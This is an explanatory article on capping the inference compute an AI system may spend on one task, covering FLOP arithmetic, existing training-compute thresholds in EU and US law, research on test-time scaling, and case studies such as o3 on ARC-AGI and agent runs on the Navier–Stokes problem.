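# Capping the compute an AI system may spend on one task

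## What inference compute is and why the law has counted training instead

A per-task cap on inference compute limits the total computation that an AI system may use on one piece of work. The idea comes from compute governance, the part of AI policy that tries to steer AI through the computing power it needs. Developers first train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. They or their customers then run the finished model to get output, which is called inference. Laws that measure computation currently count the computation used in training. But a trained model does better on many hard tasks when its operator (whoever runs it) lets it reason for longer, make more attempts or work alongside copies of itself. What the system can do therefore depends partly on the computation used after training, which a per-task cap would limit.

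### The cost of a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are fixed during training. When a user asks a question, software splits it into tokens and passes them through the model, which computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand runs. "Reasoning" models work the same way, but they produce a long stretch of intermediate working before the answer, and each token of working takes as much computation as a token of the answer.

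Each round is a forward pass, and its cost is easy to estimate in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Chip makers usually count that pair as two FLOP, a convention that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* adopts. For a model with N parameters this gives the rule:

**cost of one token ≈ 2N FLOP**

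Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some blocks of parameters for any given token. For these models, Epoch AI advises counting only the active blocks, so N stands for active parameters. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, because it adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore requires about 6ND FLOP.

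A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens, a page and a half of text, takes about 2×10^14 FLOP. A long project of 10 million tokens takes the same model about 2×10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, the figure Heim and Koessler (2024) use in an example in *Training Compute Thresholds*. At that speed, one chip would finish the short answer in less than a second and the long project in a little under two hours. Chips rarely reach their top speed when generating text, so real runs take longer. Training the model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9×10^24 FLOP, as much as four and a half million of the long projects.

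The 2N rule works well for short texts but underestimates the compute for very long ones. For each new token, a mechanism called attention also processes every earlier token in the context (the text the model is working from), so the work per token grows with the length of the context. Suppose the 100 billion parameters sit in 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide. Plain attention then adds about 4 × 80 × 10,000, or 3.2 million, FLOP per new token for every token already in the context. At 60,000 tokens of context, this addition is about as large as the 2N term, so the rule gives only about half the true figure. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the context length at which the two terms are equal varies.

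### Scaffolds and agents

A model on its own only turns text into more text. To let it act, engineers put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attributes such an agent's capability as much to the scaffold as to the model.

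Scaffolds make inference harder to count because agents reread their own context. If an agent works in 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, its final transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but a model that processes the whole context afresh at every step processes about 5 million. Operators avoid most of this repetition by caching, which means storing intermediate results between steps. The same transcript can take up to fifty times as much compute without caching as with it. The 10 million tokens of the long project above must therefore refer to tokens the model actually processed, whether it read or wrote them.

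### The training thresholds

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example would fall just short of this threshold. The provider of a model above it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

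The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the number, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission can still change it. The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, and the Commission can now impose fines.

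In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

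California adopted the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold at the time. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

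### Where inference already counts

Ansari reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice and found that none of them addresses inference. That is right for inference in ordinary use but needs qualifying for inference during development, because much of modern training consists of running a model and learning from its output.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, include "synthetic data generation" in training compute, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models explain what this covers. If a developer trains on machine-generated data that the public cannot access, the forward passes that generated it count towards the threshold, including those for data the developer discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines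 exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to run evaluations and safety tests, and to run experiments that only informed the developer's staff. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Counting the generation of synthetic data toward training compute was a choice that went against expert advice. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) preferred to treat it as a separate activity, closer to assembling a dataset than to training. One sample may be what remains after ten discarded attempts or a hundred, and the data stay useful for other models later. They excluded inference after release from thresholds aimed at developers, because customers and other downstream users would apply these techniques, but they counted the same techniques when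 a developer builds them into training. The law still draws that boundary. California's inclusion of reinforcement learning is consistent with it, since that method has a model make many attempts during training and adjusts it according to their scores.

A forward pass takes 2N FLOP regardless of how its output is used. Somewhat oddly, the EU guidelines count that compute if the output goes into a private training set, but not if it goes to a customer or to an agent the developer uses internally.

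### Why training was the convenient thing to count

Regulators wanted a number that would identify the most capable models before release. Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best one available. They started from research on "scaling laws", which had found that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute rises, and fewer errors tend to go with more capability. They also gave practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute in advance by applying the 6ND formula to the planned model size and amount of data. A cloud company can confirm the figure from usage records without seeing the developer's code. A developer who uses less training compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

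Caputo adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so only a few companies could attempt them, and a regulator could monitor those companies. The runs were also rare, had a beginning and an end, and took place at sites a regulator could find.

Inference compute is harder to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, contrasts training, which is a large computation done over a limited period inside a closed system, with the use of a released model, which may serve hundreds of millions of people from many separate copies. A single request uses far less compute than training did, but all the requests together can use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. There is no single event to report, and nobody knows the total in advance.

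Heim and Koessler intended the threshold only as a filter. They called compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they wanted it to decide which models get a closer look, with other tests deciding what happens next. A cap on inference would be more restrictive, because wrongly applying it would stop work on a task, while wrongly flagging a model only gives the developer some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

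Even as a filter, the training threshold assumes that training compute tracks capability, and that assumption was already weakening when these rules were new. Caputo warned in January 2025 that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of capability in reasoning models, which get part of their strength from compute used at inference. If inference compute can replace some training compute, a developer can stay under a training threshold and make up part of the lost capability later. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation.

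### Per task, per second, per operator

A limit on inference could take several forms, and it matters a great deal which one a proposal uses. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP per second measures the rate of computation, like the car's speed.

A per-task cap limits the total computation spent on one task. A cap of 10^18 FLOP would allow the 1,000-token answer, which uses one five-thousandth of that amount, but would stop the 10-million-token project halfway. The cap would apply in the same way whether the project took an hour or a month.

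A rate cap limits how fast a system can compute but not how much compute it can use in total. At 10^14 FLOP per second, the 10-million-token project would need at least five and a half hours. A project a hundred times larger could still finish, though it would need more than three weeks. Such a rule gives people time to notice what a system is doing and to step in, but it doesn't limit what the system can achieve given enough time. The cluster trigger in the revoked US order used the same unit, and Heim and Koessler point out that it covered hardware for running models as well as for training them. But it only required owners to report what they had. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, could complete more than four million of the 10-million-token projects in a day.

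A limit on an operator's total inference applies to everything a company, laboratory or state runs over some period. An allowance of 10^24 FLOP a month would cover five billion short answers or half a million of the long projects. It would also let a single task use the whole month's allowance, which a per-task cap is meant to prevent.

The rules also differ in what an operator has to know. An operator can in principle measure its hardware's speed and total consumption without knowing what the work is for. To enforce a per-task cap, it must also assign each stretch of computation to a particular task and user. Otherwise, a user could get twice the capped amount of compute by splitting a job between two accounts.

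## How more compute at the time of use improves results, and where the gains stop

Chess programs gained strength from computation during play long before language models existed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces the practice back to IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than a hundred million positions per second. Operators of language models can let one attempt run longer, so that each step builds on earlier ones, or run several attempts in parallel and pick from the results. The paper calls these sequential and parallel scaling, and many systems mix them.

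### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to let a reasoning model write out more steps before it answers. The model can then use an intermediate result in its next step, or go back and correct a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects extra inference to help most on tasks with objectively checkable answers, tasks that need methodical reasoning, and tasks that take people a long time. An operator can use a thousand times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question. Training a larger model doesn't allow this, because a larger model uses more compute on every task.

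A longer chain of reasoning also gives the model more chances to go wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks built to find where this happens. One prompt says the model has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all such questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. For DeepSeek R1, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, accuracy was 70% among the shortest answers and 30% among the longest.

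The R1 result is hard to interpret because a model that is already confused may write more. This is less of a problem for Opus 4, whose accuracy also fell when the researchers set the reasoning budget. But accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the researchers had to design special questions to make it fall.

Revising an answer can also make it worse. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to improve its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose with more revisions, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore chose the final answer from the whole sequence of revisions instead of taking the last one.

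### Repeated attempts

An operator can also run the same model on the same problem many times, and the randomness in picking tokens makes the attempts differ. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

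If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of solving it, 1,000 give 63%, and about 3,000 give 95%. While the chance is still small, doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. Later the gains shrink because an earlier attempt has usually solved the problem already.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems that at least one sample solves, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per fault to 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. The older Pythia models solved none of those problems even with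 10,000 samples. Repeated sampling does not help when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero or too small for any practical number of attempts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average p for a whole benchmark gives misleading results. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose average solve rate on problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH is 27%. If every problem had that p, ten attempts each would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from adding a different model. The solve rates of Llama and Gemma-7B, for example, have a correlation of 0.80.

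### Why the checker matters

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, but the user needs to know which answer that is. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. They then tried two common ways of picking an answer, taking the most frequent one and using a "reward model", a second model trained to score answers. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the success rate of these methods from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

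Repeated attempts bring their full benefit only when a checker can identify the right answer. A proof checker such as Lean comes close to the ideal, because it rejects every invalid proof. Most software has only a test suite, which some faulty programs will pass. If the checker rejects a good answer, the operator can try again. A wrong answer that passes is worse, because the operator stops and uses it.

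Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes the checker, and a the chance that it passes and is also correct. If the operator picks at random among the answers that pass, then:

**chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)**

As the number of attempts k grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success levels off at a/s, the share of passing answers that are correct. The table applies the formula to a problem with p = 0.1% and a checker that passes every correct answer.

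| Attempts | No wrong answers pass | 0.01% of wrong answers pass | 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 61% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 9.1% |

Here, the system produces about a thousand wrong answers for every correct one. A checker that catches 99% of the wrong answers still passes about ten of them along with the correct one, so the operator gets a wrong answer about ten times out of eleven. On harder problems, the checker must make fewer errors for extra attempts to be useful.

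Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They selected programs using the ordinary tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then graded them with much more thorough tests. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program that was selected, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they did not count the compute used.

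A program that passes its tests is more likely to be correct if it comes from a stronger model, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. This holds even when the tests catch a smaller share of the stronger model's mistakes. Iyengar found that the ordinary HumanEval tests passed 31% of the wrong programs from GPT-4o, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, an early open model.

Operators without a test suite often ask other language models to judge the answers. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges, and using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one made almost no difference. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change added 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples per question.

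A checker can also guide the model while it works on an answer. In beam search, the model proposes several first steps, a learned checker scores them, and the model continues only from the best. Snell and colleagues found that this worked better than generating complete answers and choosing among them when the compute budget was small, but often worse when it was large. A heavy search finds answers that score well whether or not they are correct, and some of the chosen answers were padded with repetitive steps or were only a step or two long. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

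### Working in a loop, or in a team

Much of the work since 2024 has moved from single answers to agents. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Each round gives the model information it could not have produced by thinking longer. This makes large budgets more useful, at least while the model keeps trying new things.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran one of the broadest recent tests, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and up to 999 submitted answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success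 if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model had no way to identify it. The scores without feedback are therefore closer to coverage than to what a user would get.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. Submitting more answers raised the model's score by 25.2 percentage points over its first answer when it was told whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on success. Many runs also stopped well before the budget ran out. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, which a larger budget would not change.

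The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, again counting a question as solved if any run answered it correctly. Ten runs solved 61% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, and one long run solved 42%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, using ten runs raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did better with one long run.

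Agents can also divide a task instead of each attempting all of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same compute budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because its members could research different parts of the question at once. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used up their budget dividing work that one agent could do alone. Mistakes also spread more easily in teams that didn't check members' work before combining it.

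Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage over a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. That figure is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for building applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, and adding more raised both the tokens used per agent and the total.

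### Success against the logarithm of compute

Researchers usually plot success against the logarithm of compute, so each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that such charts can make progress seem to take less compute than it does. If the line is straight and going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, reaching 60% takes a hundred times the original amount. The line must eventually flatten because success can't exceed 100%, and over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped.

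The sampling formula helps to explain the straight part. For any small p, the chance of solving a single problem climbs from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. A benchmark's problems have very different values of p, such as one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. If the problems are spread evenly over these orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) supports this account with data. The chance of failure on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the failure rate across the whole set fell much more slowly because some problems had tiny chances of success. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derived the same straight line from a theoretical model of reasoning as a search through connected skills.

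McFadyen and colleagues' results show how much the slope varies between kinds of work. The table gives the average gain from extending the budget beyond the largest one in common use. Its last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming the line is straight.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
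|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

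The last column affects how some of these results should be read. Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the researchers extended its budget by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the end. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase produced almost no improvement. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

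Where the gains stop depends on the model and the scaffold as well as on the task, so a plateau for one system is weak evidence that more compute no longer helps on that task in general. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models that the Institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports only a negligible improvement from substantially larger budgets on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises, even though one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, which would suggest that the limit was holding it back. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), however, success on Cybench rose with spending.

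### When a budget bounds capability

A cap limits what a system can do only if the system would still be improving at the cap and no method that uses less compute reaches the same result. If results have already levelled off, something else is limiting them, such as missing knowledge or a poor checker. For example, a cap of 16,000 tokens on the HealthBench tasks would have lowered the tested models' scores by almost nothing.

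Where scores are still rising with the logarithm of compute, the loss from a cap depends on the proportion by which it cuts the budget. On FrontierMath, scores rise by about 12 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. If that rise is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, cutting the budget from 10 million to 5 million tokens would lose only about 3.5 points. Losing all 12 would require a cap of 1 million tokens.

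Better methods can recover much of the performance lost under a cap. When Snell and colleagues matched their method to the difficulty of each question, they got about the same results as simple repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. A saving of that size on FrontierMath would recover about 7 of the 12 points lost under the 1-million-token cap. Judging a cap therefore requires an estimate of the best result anyone can achieve at each compute budget, with any available model and method. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used. A cap chosen to restrict the DeepSeek runs could therefore have had no effect on Claude Opus 4.8.

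A cap can have a larger effect on a single hard problem than on an average score. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the checker is perfect, allowing 100 attempts instead of 1,000 cuts the overall chance of success from 63% to 9.5%. But independent attempts need no communication, so ten users making 100 attempts each have a combined 63% chance. A long run is harder to divide among users because each step depends on earlier ones. Newer models do better on FrontierMath with one long run, which makes caps somewhat harder to get around.

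Nobody can measure the best achievable curve directly. McFadyen and colleagues used a deliberately simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound on what the models could do. If a system produces the dangerous result while staying under a cap, the cap is too loose. A failure is much weaker evidence that the cap is tight enough, because a better scaffold or checker might have succeeded with the same compute.

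## What the most expensive runs have achieved

Developers have published enough about a few very large runs to estimate how low a cap would have had to be to stop them. In 2024 an early reasoning model used up to 57 million tokens on each puzzle in a test. In 2026 about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem in mathematics. Late in 2026 a model broke into a well-secured simulated network at a median cost of $168, a result that matters because the cost was so low.

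### A puzzle test at two budgets

In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its reasoning model o3. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles at two compute budgets, one about 172 times the other.

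| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, latest estimate | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The extra compute raised the score by about 12 percentage points and roughly halved the failures. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, that is about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the rate McFadyen and colleagues later measured on Humanity's Last Exam.

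The estimated dollar costs have changed since the test, although the token counts have not. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize used another model's price. The first estimate for the smaller budget was $6,677 for 400 published puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens, as Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, and the estimate rose to about $200 per puzzle, as Data Phoenix reported. At that price the larger budget would have come to more than $34,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the costs in the table. A cap of $100 per puzzle would have allowed the smaller run at the first and last of these prices, but not at the o1-pro price.

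A cap between 335,000 and 57 million tokens would have stopped the larger run but not the smaller one. It would not have held every system to o3's lower score. ARC Prize says that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its public competition could already reach 81% on a private set of puzzles. A rate cap would have done even less, because it would only have slowed the larger run. At the smaller run's average speed, the larger one would have taken just under four hours per puzzle instead of 14 minutes.

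ARC Prize credited the model more than the budget, and wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. The scores are consistent with this, since o3 on the smaller budget scored about 70 points higher than GPT-4o, and the larger budget added another 12. But the comparison is confounded, because even the smaller budget was hundreds of pages of text per puzzle, and OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, so even the smaller run was poor value at the time. That changed quickly, as Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

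### When the setup matters more than the spending

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) stresses. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

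The two setups are scaffolds that differ in what the model can remember. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The adapted scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score and the cost of the whole test for GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, at six levels of reasoning effort, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the reasoning.

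| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

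The model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the adapted setup than with maximum reasoning on the standard setup, and it cost 10% less. On the adapted setup, going from no reasoning to the maximum added only two points. Better memory also saved compute. On the games the model solved with both setups, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished more than three times as fast.

More reasoning usually reduced the total compute used on the test, probably because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and each move requires another call to the model. A rule that limited reasoning per step could therefore raise total compute and lower the score. The low reasoning setting on the standard setup was an exception, scoring worse than no reasoning at all, and it is hard to say why.

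A cap on total spending would have stopped every run on the standard setup before it stopped the best run, which scored 99.9% and cost about $18,800. The standard runs all scored lower and cost more. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the scaffold. That is right about the gap between the two setups, but it leaves out the rise on the standard setup, from under 1% for the March models to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That rise came from newer models, and possibly in part from larger budgets.

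### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

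OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set an unreleased model, "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. Agents worked in groups and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave groups different versions of each problem, so that some looked for a proof and others for a disproof.

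In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier problems, a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

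OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison priced the 300 billion at $15 million, using GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At those rates, Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million, which fits the executives' description, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

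### Estimating the compute

OpenAI did not publish a FLOP count, but the 2N rule gives a rough estimate. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2×10^11 FLOP. If each of 10,000 agents also wrote 100 tokens per second for the full 88 hours, together they would have computed at 2×10^17 FLOP per second and used about 6×10^22 FLOP in total.

The published token count gives a better estimate. At 100 tokens per second, the agents would have written 317 billion tokens, but OpenAI reports 130 billion. Using the reported figure lowers the total to about 2.6×10^22 FLOP and the average speed to about 8×10^16 FLOP per second. The lower count implies that each agent wrote about 41 tokens per second on average, or that fewer than 10,000 agents were running for part of the time.

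The model's size and the number of tokens the agents read are undisclosed. Reading could have used more compute than writing, because every agent that reads a message has to process it separately. The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. If each message was 500 tokens long and 100 agents read it, reading would have taken about as many tokens as writing. In the extreme case where all 10,000 agents read every message, reading would have taken about a hundred times as many tokens as writing. The table covers a range of values for model size and tokens read.

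| Active parameters | 130 billion tokens (writing only) | 10 times as many tokens | 100 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.6×10^21 | 2.6×10^22 | 2.6×10^23 |
| 100 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 2.6×10^23 | 2.6×10^24 |
| 1 trillion | 2.6×10^23 | 2.6×10^24 | 2.6×10^25 |

The reported cost suggests that the true figure is above 2.6×10^22. An A100 chip at top speed would do that much computation in about 23,000 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per hour, that would cost less than $50,000, but OpenAI's executives spoke of millions. Part of the gap may come from chips running far below their top speed, or from executives quoting list prices. A larger model and a lot of input text would explain the rest. Attention over long contexts would add more computation, as would any model calls that OpenAI left out of its count.

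Even so, the run used little compute compared with a training run. The writing-only estimate for 100 billion parameters is about 1/400 of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and only the extreme high end of the table exceeds it.

### What would have stopped the proof

A cap of 10^21 FLOP on the whole effort would have stopped the Navier–Stokes run under every assumption in the table, but it might have allowed the Euler result. The Euler work took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At the same pace per agent, 5,000 agent-hours comes to about 1.5×10^20 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. OpenAI's staff then used the Euler result in the larger effort, so a cap that allowed the smaller project would have left the agents with a useful start on the larger one.

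Divided equally among the 10,000 agents, the 130 billion tokens come to 13 million each, or about 2.6×10^18 FLOP. That is slightly more than the 10-million-token project used as an example earlier and less than the 30 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed for a single software task. A cap of 3×10^18 FLOP that treated each agent's work as a separate task would therefore have allowed the entire run, leaving aside the compute the agents used for reading.

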